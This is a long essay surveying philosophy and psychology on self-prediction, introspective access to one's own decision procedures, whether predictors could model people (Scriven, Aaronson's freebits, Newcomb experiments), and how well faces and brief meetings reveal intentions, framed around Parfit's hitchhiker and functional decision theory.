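People with a poor record should perhaps not trust a decision of this kind. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White considers someone who would like to ring his mother on Mother's Day but has good evidence that he will end up saying something cruel. Although he could ring and be kind, White thinks he arguably should not ring, because responsible people take their own likely failures into account.

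White also sees the problem with relying on such forecasts too readily. He describes a friend who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away, as though his own behaviour were something to speculate about. A traveller who told the driver "people like me usually pay" would have the same problem. Her answer might be better evidence than a solemn promise, but the driver could fairly complain that she had given him a prediction when he asked for a commitment.

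People can also use self-prediction as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who expects to let out a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it today, when it will make him popular. White rules out using a weakness one expects to show as a reason to profit from it, but he accepts that Pierre may tell the secret early if waiting would do his friend more harm. An honest traveller who doubts herself could likewise use her prediction to protect the driver, for instance by handing him her bank card before they set off.

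### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The philosopher Isaac Levi, developing an argument of Wolfgang Spohn's, held that a person can't coherently assign probabilities to her options while she is choosing between them. In his phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, a traveller who is still deciding what to do has no forecast of her choice to show the driver.

Part of the argument is that such a probability would be useless. White describes someone in bed who judges that she will probably stay there. If this persuades her to get up, she is no longer likely to stay in bed, so her reason for getting up is gone. She can't sensibly treat it as a reason to stay in bed either, because as long as she thinks the choice is hers, she thinks she can overturn the prediction.

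One traditional way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is, such as rain, is to find the odds at which she would bet on it. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, explains why Spohn and Levi thought this method fails for a person's own options. Suppose a bystander in town offers the traveller a $100 ticket that returns $1,500 if she pays the driver. She buys it, pays him his $1,000, and ends up $400 better off than if she had refused both. She would buy it even if she had been sure a minute earlier that she would keep the money. Because the ticket makes paying profitable, her willingness to buy it doesn't show how likely she thought she was to pay.

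Rabinowicz questioned these arguments, and Levi answered him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Joyce, who defends Rachel's choice in Newcomb's problem, also rejects Levi's view. He thinks it relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief, and that people can't count as free agents unless they can hold beliefs about their own acts while deliberating. But he agrees that these beliefs don't help to justify the act. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects the main arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests several ways a theory of choice could use such probabilities.

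Hájek's critics think he has attacked too strong a claim or misread its basis. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, complains that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. The philosophers Liu and Price trace the thesis to what they call transparency. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining normally answers by considering the weather, not by examining her mind. Similarly, someone who asks what she is about to do normally answers by considering what to do. On this account, a person can still guess what she will do, but in guessing she steps back from deciding. Much of the dispute then depends on what people mean by words like "credence" and "deliberation".

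White thinks the argument about usefulness is correct but covers only the choice a person is making at the moment. Levi himself accepted this limit. A person deciding whether to phone her mother can still predict what she will say once her mother answers. So an ordinary traveller deciding in the desert what to tell the driver can also predict whether she will pay him in town.

On Arbital's account, a follower of LDT runs the same calculation in the desert that she will run at the cash machine, so she makes the later choice early. If Levi is right, a prior probability that she will pay would be of no use to her. This is only a small problem for FDT, because the theory doesn't require her to assign a probability to her answer before she has worked it out. Her forecast comes at the end of her deliberation, and it shows in her face.

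### Explaining a choice after making it

Psychologists have mostly tested self-knowledge by asking people to explain choices they have already made, which measures how well they can describe their decision procedures. The driver, however, depends on the traveller correctly predicting what she will do, and people can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. A man who buys the same detergent every month can predict his next purchase and still be wrong about why he buys it. A traveller may know exactly how much she cares about money and about gratitude and still not know whether she will pay, because she can't tell how grateful she will feel once she is safe.

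The best-known evidence against people's descriptions comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

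Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors elsewhere. They had 81 male students memorise pairs of words, some of which would nudge them towards a particular answer later. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The pairs raised the rate of such answers from 10% to 20%, but the students almost always gave other explanations, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. People also reported influences that weren't there. When 152 students read an extract from a novel, a passage about a filthy crib made no detectable difference to how moving they found it, but 86% of those who had read the passage thought it had made the extract more moving.

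Nisbett and Wilson admitted that their experiments had limits. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly, and others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. The experiments also didn't show that people could never give accurate reports, for instance if they had been trained to notice their thoughts and were interrupted in the middle of a choice. The researchers themselves were no better at predicting which influences would work than their subjects were at reporting them.

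*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. The study showed that people were unaware of a cause of their decision, but introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not everything that set it off. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to show that the traveller knows her own decision procedure. In the sense that matters for LDT, that procedure includes whatever turns her situation into a choice. If something as trivial as position sways her without her knowing, her model of her procedure is wrong, even if she clearly remembers thinking.

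### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed each participant pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why he or she had chosen it. According to an online textbook from Lumen Learning, the 120 students in the study noticed only 13% of the swaps at once. Including suspicions they voiced later, they detected no more than 26%. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

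*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a follow-up in which 80 people each chose from 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds per choice and three swaps per person. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared 163 explanations of undetected swaps with 228 explanations of real choices, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. People praised the eyes or nose of a face they had rejected in much the same way as those of a face they had chosen.

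Recent work suggests that politeness explains some of this blindness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured participants' pupils, which widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything, and concluded that people often detect the swap but hesitate to say so. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments that varied how competent the experimenter seemed. Participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

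Reluctance to speak up probably isn't the whole explanation. In the online experiment in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedback*, people still accepted options they hadn't chosen after being told to watch for false feedback. A widening pupil also doesn't amount to knowing what one chose. But the original detection rates now look like a poor estimate of how much people fail to notice. In any case, the experiments test whether people recognise a choice and can explain it afterwards, and the researchers didn't ask participants to predict which face they would prefer.

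The philosopher Peter Carruthers used findings like these to argue that people learn about their own decisions in much the same way as they learn about other people's. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Uwe Peters, 2014) summarises the view he presents in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). According to Carruthers, people have direct access to what they see and feel and to the words that run through their heads, but not to their judgements, intentions and decisions. They learn about those by interpreting themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others, though they usually have more evidence about themselves.

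One of his examples is a patient called Joe, whose surgeons had separated the two hemispheres of his brain. Experimenters flashed the instruction "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he got up to leave. When they asked why, he sincerely answered that he wanted to get a Coke. People with ordinary brains also misread themselves. For example, they are more likely to think they agree with a weak argument if they nod while listening to it.

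Suppose the traveller thinks in so many words, "I'll pay him." According to Carruthers, that sentence is evidence about what she has decided rather than the decision itself, since it leads to nothing unless she has also decided to do what it describes. She would then know even her own decisions only by interpretation, so she could still decide to pay but might be mistaken about whether she had. Predicting and deciding would differ less from the inside than they seem to.

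Peters is sympathetic to Carruthers but raises a difficult case. Some patients have a hand that performs complicated actions against their will, such as stealing a relative's ice cream, and they insist that they didn't intend it. Others compulsively use whatever object is in front of them and see nothing odd about it. One patient had both conditions at once, with the unwelcome actions in his left hand and the untroubling ones in his right. This makes it hard to say that the ability to interpret oneself works in the patients who protest and has broken down in those who don't, because a single ability can hardly be both intact and broken. The case is more a puzzle for Carruthers than a refutation. Even if he is right, interpretation can be accurate, so we would still need to find out how often people get themselves wrong.

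### How well people know what they weigh

The best recent answer comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), by Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson and colleagues. Its five studies, with 1,144 participants in all, tested what people know about how they choose between options with many features. Some participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between films and later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. After choosing, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature and how they had turned the weights into a choice.

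The researchers then inferred from each person's choices what weights and method they had most likely used. They compared the reported weights with the inferred ones using a correlation, which is 1 when the reports match the pattern in the choices perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

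Morris and colleagues also had to rule out that participants were inferring their weights and methods from their own choices, as an outsider could. So they showed other people the same choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the chooser's weights and method. The choosers were not paid for accuracy, but their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the real weights for homes as the observers' guesses did, and five times as much for films. The result also surprised specialists. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

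These findings are strong evidence that people know more about their choices than the stocking study suggests. But people were worst at identifying the rule that turns what they want into a choice, which is the part that matters most for FDT. Standard FDT requires a person to know this rule as well as her weights, which correspond roughly to what she wants. Only 35% and 36% of the people choosing homes, and 47% of those choosing films, correctly identified their whole method. That is two to three times the rate expected from guessing among the six methods. These were also simple choices, in which a table listed every relevant feature.

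Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted who would do well, including how much insight people thought they had. So a traveller who feels she knows herself thoroughly has little reason to trust her self-knowledge more than another person's. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* also warns that people may have motives to stay ignorant of what drives their social choices, and paying a debt to a stranger is a social choice.

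In another large test, *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker result. They gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 familiar biases, such as the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, and asked them whether and how each bias had affected them. The answers correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, so people evidently notice some of what sways them but miss a good deal.

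### Forecasting one's own conduct

In all of these reports, participants described how they had chosen, and nobody checked whether they could say what they would choose next. Older research did include forecasts. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. According to Nisbett and Wilson, Latané and Darley also described their experiments to other people and asked them to predict how they and others would act, either alone or with other people present. These people uniformly predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. They were wrong about how their behavior would change with their circumstances, which people must predict correctly to know their own policy.

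In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared forecasts of generosity with actual behaviour. People overestimated how generous and cooperative they would be themselves, but predicted other people's behaviour more accurately. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, even a driver who reads faces perfectly would therefore see only the traveller's own optimistic forecast. The traveller would predict her behaviour better by asking what most people would do in her place and assuming that she is much like them.

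Other people may know someone's habits as well as she does. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl took people's ratings of their own everyday behaviour and ratings by people close to them, and compared both with recordings from their daily lives. Close friends and relatives were as accurate overall as the people themselves, though each group could add something the other had missed. The study measured how well people know what someone typically does, not how well they know how she decides. The driver also has only a few minutes with the traveller and can't consult anyone close to her.

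It doesn't matter to the driver why she pays, as long as she does. Suppose she believes that she always repays people out of gratitude, when in fact she does it because she can't bear an angry scene. She is wrong about how she decides, but if the driver takes her to the cash machine himself, she will pay him the $1,000 as she predicted. If he lets her send it by post, she will promise just as sincerely, but she probably won't pay, because there will be no scene to avoid.

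## Whether a predictor can model a person's decision procedure

The woman who sincerely promises to post the money and then doesn't has misjudged herself, but someone who knew her better might have predicted her choice. To predict it in the way that matters most for FDT, that person would need a model of how she decides. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that any technology could give someone a good enough model.

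### Choosing to defy a prediction

People can set out to prove a predictor wrong, which is one reason to doubt that it can model their decision procedures. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurer who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, so he drives more carefully and avoids one.

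Scriven, a philosopher, was more interested in a stronger kind of defiance. He imagines someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about any other difference between her options. She knows what information the predictor has about her, and she has time to work out what it implies before she chooses. Scriven argues that nobody could rationally forecast her choice:

1. Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that she will choose A.
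2. She has the same information, so she can work out that he expects her to choose A.
3. She wants to surprise him and is able to choose something else, so she does.
4. A forecast that followed from true information is then false, which is impossible. So his information either contains a mistake or implies no forecast at all.

Allowing for her defiance and expecting B instead doesn't help the predictor, because she can work that out too and choose A. Lewis and Richardson point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that however many times he reverses his forecast, she only has to reconstruct the final one.

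Psychologists already knew that people can defy a forecast they have been told, and that keeping the forecast secret avoids the problem. Scriven's chooser can defy a forecast without being told it. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he writes. He doesn't deny that her choice has causes, and he thinks a psychologist could explain it afterwards.

Scriven argues that a person can do the opposite of a prediction she hears, even if the predictor knows everything about her, though he admits that the point is fairly trivial. He supports it with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses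 matched is one in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an omniscient predictor would have announced.

Lewis and Richardson object instead to Scriven's assumption that the predictor and the person he is predicting both have time to finish their calculations. He has to work out what she will do, which depends on her calculations about him, and she has to work out what he will forecast, which depends on his calculations about her. If each has to calculate for an hour longer than the other, whoever has enough extra time will finish, but no amount of time will let them both finish. If only the predictor finishes, she can't find out the forecast in time to defy it, and he is right. If only she finishes, he has to guess.

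For any given predictor, there may be a chooser who can defy it, and for any given chooser, there may be a predictor who can foresee her choice. Scriven's argument requires a chooser whom no predictor could foresee, but it doesn't show that one exists. He could imagine a chooser with no limit on how long she can calculate, but then the predictor could be unlimited too, and either both could finish or neither would ever stop.

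The reply is convincing, and it applies easily to people, since a laboratory could spend months studying a choice that someone makes in a minute. Aaronson (2013) adds in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the person it predicts.

Scriven's chooser must also know herself at least as well as the predictor does, in every respect that affects his forecast. Scriven suggests that she could employ her own observers to study her. Without such help, the people best able to carry out Scriven's strategy would be self-aware agents of the kind that standard FDT assumes. People who don't know what influences their choices are easier to predict, at least for someone who does know.

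### Forecasts the chooser cannot reconstruct

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor hides both his forecast and the information behind it. If he hid only the forecast, the chooser could use that information to reconstruct it. Because he hides both, the chooser can't, and Scriven's argument gives no reason to think that such a predictor is impossible. Scriven also allows that predictors with a skill they can't explain, such as experienced clinicians, can succeed for as long as the skill remains unexplained. A driver who reads faces by instinct would be another such predictor.

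Newcomb's chooser usually has no general wish to surprise the predictor either. Suppose she only wants money and somehow works out the forecast. If the predictor expects her to take one box, she takes both and gets $1,001,000. If he expects her to take both, the opaque box is empty, and she still does best by taking both. He can safely forecast that she will take both, because she has no motive to prove that forecast wrong.

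In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a person who cares more about surprising the predictor than about getting rich can resolve to take both boxes if she sees the million and to leave the $1,000 behind if she doesn't. The predictor's forecast will then be wrong whatever he puts in the box.

The driver in the hitchhiker problem is in a safer position. By giving the traveller a lift, he shows her that he expects her to pay, so she could prove him wrong by refusing. But if he expects her to refuse and leaves her in the desert, she never gets a chance to prove him wrong.

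Trying to outguess a predictor is risky for a person who doesn't know what the predictor knows. Scriven notes that she can overestimate him as well as underestimate him. She might reject the obvious option because she thinks he is clever, when he was ignorant and expected her to choose the other one. She could toss a coin instead, but with only two options he would still be right half the time.

A predictor who knows a person's self-forecast can also use it against her. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a game in which only one of several closed boxes contains a prize. The predictor knows how likely she thinks she is to choose each box. If there are three boxes, he puts the prize in the first one she gives a probability of one third or less. Suppose she gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. She can work out that the prize is in the second box, yet by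 her own estimate she has a 70% chance of choosing a different one.

She could take the second box, but if she had been confident she would, her self-forecast would have been different and the prize would have been somewhere else. This predictor doesn't have to know more about her than she does.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, Hoang finds that the right choice depends on how much more the predictor knows than the person choosing. The analysis treats a person's choice as evidence, as EDT does. In Hoang's version, the predictor estimates the probability that the person will take one box and puts $1,000,000 in that box with that probability. If he has only the information she has, she already knows his estimate. If the estimate is 60%, taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $601,000, so she takes both. If he knows so much more that he will almost certainly be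 right, taking one box is worth about $1,000,000 and taking both is worth about $1,000.

On this analysis, taking one box makes sense only for someone who thinks the predictor knows her better than she knows herself. FDT, however, recommends taking one box even to an agent who knows her own procedure perfectly, as long as the predictor has modelled it accurately.

If a predictor has modelled a person's deliberation, she can know that his forecast will match her choice without knowing what she will choose, and she still has to deliberate. Similarly, someone can know that two calculators will show the same answer without knowing the answer, and each calculator still has to do the sum. The blogger thiagovscoelho overlooks this case in arguing that nobody could rationally believe she was facing Newcomb's problem. According to the argument, to believe that her choice will match the forecast without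 already knowing what she will choose, she has to believe in some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism settles her choice regardless of her deliberation, she has nothing to decide, and if it leaves the choice open to deliberation, she can't know in advance that the forecast will match.

### Could anyone copy a brain well enough?

Modelling a person's deliberation might mean copying much of her brain. Aaronson points out that she could base her choice in Newcomb's problem on anything she liked, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. To allow reliably for every such possibility, a predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to a second copy of her. Aaronson calls the prediction task "you-complete", by analogy with the computer science term for a problem whose solution would solve every other problem in its class. He would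 take one box because he might be the copy, which is much the same reason Critch gives.

Aaronson then asks whether the laws of physics allow such a copy. He is looking for a kind of unpredictability in which no outsider could even find reliable probabilities for what a person will do. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Ordinary randomness would not be enough. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the exact probabilities, and Aaronson doesn't think anyone would call the atom free.

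Aaronson finds one possible source of it in the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which says that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The simplest example is a qubit, which combines the values 0 and 1 with weights α and β. A copying machine would take this qubit and a blank one and return two qubits in the first one's state. The pair would have a weight of α² for both qubits being 0, β² for both being 1, and αβ for each of the two mixed combinations. Quantum processes are linear, so they can't square the weights or multiply them by each other. Measuring the qubit doesn't help, because a measurement reveals only one bit of information and destroys the rest.

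Aaronson suggests that some qubits, which he calls freebits, may have kept their states since the early universe without passing through anything that a predictor could have measured. A freebit might change a decision if, for example, the brain absorbed a photon that slightly disturbed the molecules near a channel in a neuron. The neuron might then fire when it otherwise wouldn't have, and set off others.

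Aaronson doesn't claim that this happens, and says he is sceptical of the whole picture. The effect would have to reach the rest of the brain quickly enough to matter. It would also have to leave no other large traces, because a predictor could measure those instead. He thinks neuroscience and physics may eventually settle whether such effects exist, and he sees it as a strength of the idea that they could refute it.

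Whether a predictor can model a person's decision procedure depends largely on how detailed the copy must be. Aaronson imagines a computer program that converses like a human and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break ties between equally good options. A predictor could copy the program exactly without the gerbil, and the copy would go wrong only where the original had to break a tie. Brains might be similar if everything that matters for thinking happens at a much larger scale than that at which the no-cloning theorem becomes relevant. Alternatively, the unpredictable part might be inseparable from the thinking. Aaronson leaves this as an open question for neuroscience.

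A coarse model of a person is enough to predict many choices, even if nobody can make a perfect copy. Aaronson accepts that people can be extremely predictable. Hardly anyone would need a brain scan to predict that the head of General Motors won't arrive at work naked tomorrow. Omicron, the weak predictor in Soares's notes, relies on the same predictability. She can foresee that someone will take one box, but not what he will draw. A person could base her choice on the name of a childhood friend, but few people would, so a predictor who ignored that possibility would rarely be wrong.

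Aaronson also imagines a machine that predicts what people will order for dinner and which socks they will wear, but regularly fails to predict their life-changing decisions. It is hard to say which kind of choice the traveller faces, because most people repay debts routinely but few have had to decide whether to cheat someone who saved their life.

### What predictors have managed so far

The choices that scientists have predicted from brain activity are far simpler than the traveller's. Aaronson describes experiments that Benjamin Libet began in the 1970s, in which electrical activity built up in people's brains up to a second and a half before they decided to flick a finger. The experiments didn't establish how often the same activity occurred without a flick, so it is unclear how well it could have been used to predict a flick.

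Soon and colleagues, whose work Aaronson also discusses, later used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press four or more seconds ahead. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Aaronson had once written a program that did better without scans. People pressed G or H in whatever order they liked, and the program used patterns in their earlier presses to predict the next one. It was regularly right about 70% of the time. The comparison favors the program, because Soon and colleagues left long delays between presses to prevent their result from depending on such patterns.

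Neither method represents how a person weighs reasons. The scans pick up early signs of a person's choice, and the program uses her habits to predict what she will do. The participants also had no particular reason to prefer one button to the other, so they had very little to weigh.

Other researchers have built models from what people choose and say. Centaur (2025) is a language model trained on the choices of large numbers of people in psychology experiments. It mainly predicts what people tend to do in a given task, though it can use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions for that person. Another group interviewed about 1,000 people and had a language model answer questions as each of them would. Projects with a similar aim build "digital twins" of people from their survey answers.

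These simulations are at least about particular people, but one that relies on an interview starts from the person's own account of herself. If she thinks she repays people out of gratitude, but really does so because she dreads an angry scene, the simulation may repeat her mistake and predict that she will post the money. It could match most of her answers to a questionnaire without representing how she decides.

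### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Several experimenters have put people in something like Newcomb's problem, sometimes with a predictor that did not exist. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told participants that a computer program had analysed their choices and predicted what they would do in a final problem. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), 65% of participants took one box and 35% took both.

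The same paper argues that this was not a true Newcomb problem. The claimed accuracy was 92% for people who took one box but 83% for people who took both, and the stakes were only around a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than money. The low stakes are the more serious problem, because people playing for so little may have taken one box out of curiosity. The difference in accuracy doesn't change what a follower of EDT should do, since taking one box is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points on average and taking both is worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5.

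The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised the further possibility that participants thought the program had predicted only their first inclination. Someone who believed this could change her mind and take both boxes without expecting the second to be empty. *When to take one box, when to take two* says there is little reason to think that participants understood the instructions this way.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people one box containing $1 and another containing either $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, and others that a random device had determined what was in the second box. No system had predicted anything. In the first study, 41 of 100 people in the AI group took only the uncertain box, compared with 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second study, with 601 people,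 the figures were 45% for the AI group and 15.3% for the random group. Letting people message a chatbot beforehand made almost no difference.

The researchers also described everyday situations with the same structure, such as a job interview. People chose the equivalent of one box in 36.6% of cases when a human expert had supposedly predicted their choice, 26.7% when an AI system had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

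It's not clear that these people were following EDT. In the second study, participants in the AI groups thought on average that the system was right about 62% or 63% of the time. At 62%, taking one box is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and taking both is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14, so even a follower of EDT should take both. People who took one box also rated the system about as accurate as those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people differ in how closely they tie their actions to what they expect themselves to do.

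These results show that people respond to the idea of a predictor, but not that anyone can predict what people will do. People's preference for one box lowered their earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with always taking both, depending on what the system was supposed to have predicted. A follower of FDT who knew that nobody had modelled her would have taken both boxes.

In their last study, participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. The system predicted one box every time for some participants and two boxes every time for the others. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because many of the participants predicted to take both boxes gradually began to do so. A predictor's record can therefore improve even if it learns nothing about anyone, so a good record is weak evidence that it has modelled how people decide.

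*Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* came closer to a working predictor. The researchers tracked how participants moved a computer mouse while the task was explained and while they chose. These movements helped the researchers predict decisions in advance with 73% accuracy. How impressive this is depends on how evenly participants split between taking one box and two. If 65% had taken one box, as in the 1992 experiment, always predicting one box would have been 65% accurate.

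A person's mouse movements can provide some information about how she in particular is responding to a choice, which a model of what most people do cannot. But a researcher can learn which movements go with which choice without knowing the reasons for either, much as a driver might learn what honest passengers look like without knowing why they pay.

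## What faces and brief meetings reveal about intentions

The driver who finds a stranded traveller can ask her whether she will pay, watch her face as she answers, and drive off if he doesn't believe her. He has no brain scans or record of her earlier choices to rely on. Yudkowsky cast Paul Ekman as the driver because Ekman was famous for arguing that faces reveal what people are trying to hide.

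### What Ekman claimed

*Micro Expressions*, published by Paul Ekman Group, the company that teaches Ekman's methods, distinguishes microexpressions from ordinary expressions, which last between half a second and four seconds and fit what the person is saying. A microexpression lasts half a second or less and involuntarily shows an emotion that the person is concealing. According to the company, nobody can prevent it. Elsewhere the company says that untrained people detect deception no better than chance, but that its training tools can teach them to spot expressions as brief as 1/25 of a second.

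Scientific American's *Humans Are Pretty Lousy Lie Detectors* traces the theory to a 1969 paper by Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who argued that hidden emotions sometimes show in the face, arms, hands, legs and feet. Part of the idea dates back to 1872, when Darwin suggested that people can't completely suppress some of the facial movements that go with an emotion, and can't produce some of them at will (ten Brinke, Porter and Baker, 2011). The usual explanation is that a voluntary and an involuntary system in the brain compete to control the same muscles, and the involuntary one briefly overrides the other.

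This helps the driver only if liars produce microexpressions, he notices them, and honest travellers produce fewer or different ones.

### How often the face slips

In *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Porter and ten Brinke showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images. Participants responded to each image with a genuine or deceptive expression. To deceive, they faked an emotion, kept a straight face, or covered one emotion with another. The researchers examined 697 expressions frame by frame, 104,550 frames in all, each lasting 1/30 of a second.

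People who masked one emotion with another showed more inconsistent expressions than people who responded genuinely, so Darwin seems to have been partly right. But only 2% of the expressions contained microexpressions, all from about a fifth of the participants, and each microexpression involved only the upper or lower half of the face. A later experiment with 1,711 expressions also found no full-face microexpressions, and only a quarter of its participants showed partial ones. It did find that strong emotions were harder to mask than weak ones.

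Nobody in these experiments had much to lose, and faces might reveal more when a lie matters. In *Cry Me a River* (2012), ten Brinke and Porter studied 78 real public pleas for the return of a missing person, some of them from people who were lying about what had happened. The liars were worse at looking sad and showed signs of happiness. These signs were full expressions that lasted about a second or longer, while microexpressions didn't distinguish the liars from the honest pleaders.

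If liars with a lot at stake give themselves away at normal speed, the driver doesn't need Ekman's training to see it. But these liars had to act out a grief they didn't feel, whereas a traveller dying of thirst is desperate whether or not she means to pay. She is afraid of dying in either case, and the fear on her face could also be fear that he will catch her lying or that he won't believe the truth.

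There is some exploratory evidence that very brief expressions can distinguish people who lie about a crime they intend to commit from people who tell the truth about their plans. This is closer to the driver's question than a reaction to a picture is. But few researchers have measured how long expressions last, and Scientific American reports that Ekman himself thinks microexpressions don't occur very often.

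Skill at spotting microexpressions doesn't seem to make people better at catching lies. In 2019 Jordan and colleagues gave one group Ekman's training in spotting them, another group a bogus training and a third group none. The first group judged lies no better than the others. Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues found that people's ability to recognise microexpressions and other subtle expressions was unrelated to how accurately they judged whether someone was lying. People with more empathy did slightly worse.

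### How well people catch lies

Most people are bad at judging a stranger's honesty, even when they use everything they can see and hear. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without special equipment or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

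Suppose the driver is an average judge, who believes 61 out of 100 honest travellers and 53 out of 100 liars. If half of all stranded travellers are lying, a traveller he believes has a 61/114, or 54%, chance of being honest, up from 50% before he looked at her. If 80% of travellers are honest, the chance rises from 80% to 82%. He would then judge 58% of travellers correctly, while a driver who believed everybody would judge 80% correctly.

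People are biased towards believing others, which makes them more accurate about truths than about lies. Their overall accuracy of 54% therefore depends on the proportion of statements that are true, and experimenters nearly always use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind, focusing on the bias towards belief.

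Bond and DePaulo don't think the ability is negligible. By the standards of social psychology, the effect is a little larger than most. But people's accuracy is far below the 99% that Yudkowsky and Soares gave their driver.

People may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs, in which case teaching them the right ones should help, or because there are few good signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations with four meta-analyses, the first of which covered 66 behavioural cues. People tend to think someone is lying when the person seems incompetent or torn. The analyses suggest that people's intuitions about such cues are better than their stated theories, and that people fail mainly because the cues are weak. A computer could measure movements that no human would see, but it would also need signs that reliably go with lying.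 To help the driver, a good laboratory result would have to hold for people the computer had never seen and for lies told with a life at stake.

An average might hide a few excellent judges, and the fictional driver is supposed to be one. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan found a minority of psychotherapists who were quick to spot lies about feelings, and some police officers who were good at spotting lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo replied that a short test will always produce some high scores by luck. When they corrected for this, almost no difference in ability remained. Their method doesn't rule out a rare expert, especially one judging a familiar kind of lie, but anyone who claims to have found such experts needs to show that those experts keep scoring well.

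### Strangers who forecast each other's choices

Studies of lying concern whether a statement is true, while the driver wants to know what someone will do. Frank's theory of conscience requires that people can recognise honesty in a stranger, so in 1993 he ran an experiment closer to the driver's problem with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the method and compares it with later versions.

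Ninety-nine people who hadn't met before talked in groups of three for half an hour. They knew that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with the other two. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Players could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. Each person forecast what the other two would do, which gave 198 forecasts.

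Players cooperated in about 74% of their choices. Those who expected someone to cooperate were right 81% of the time, and those who expected someone to defect were right 57% of the time, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26%. Players identified about nine in ten of the people who cooperated but only about four in ten of those who defected.

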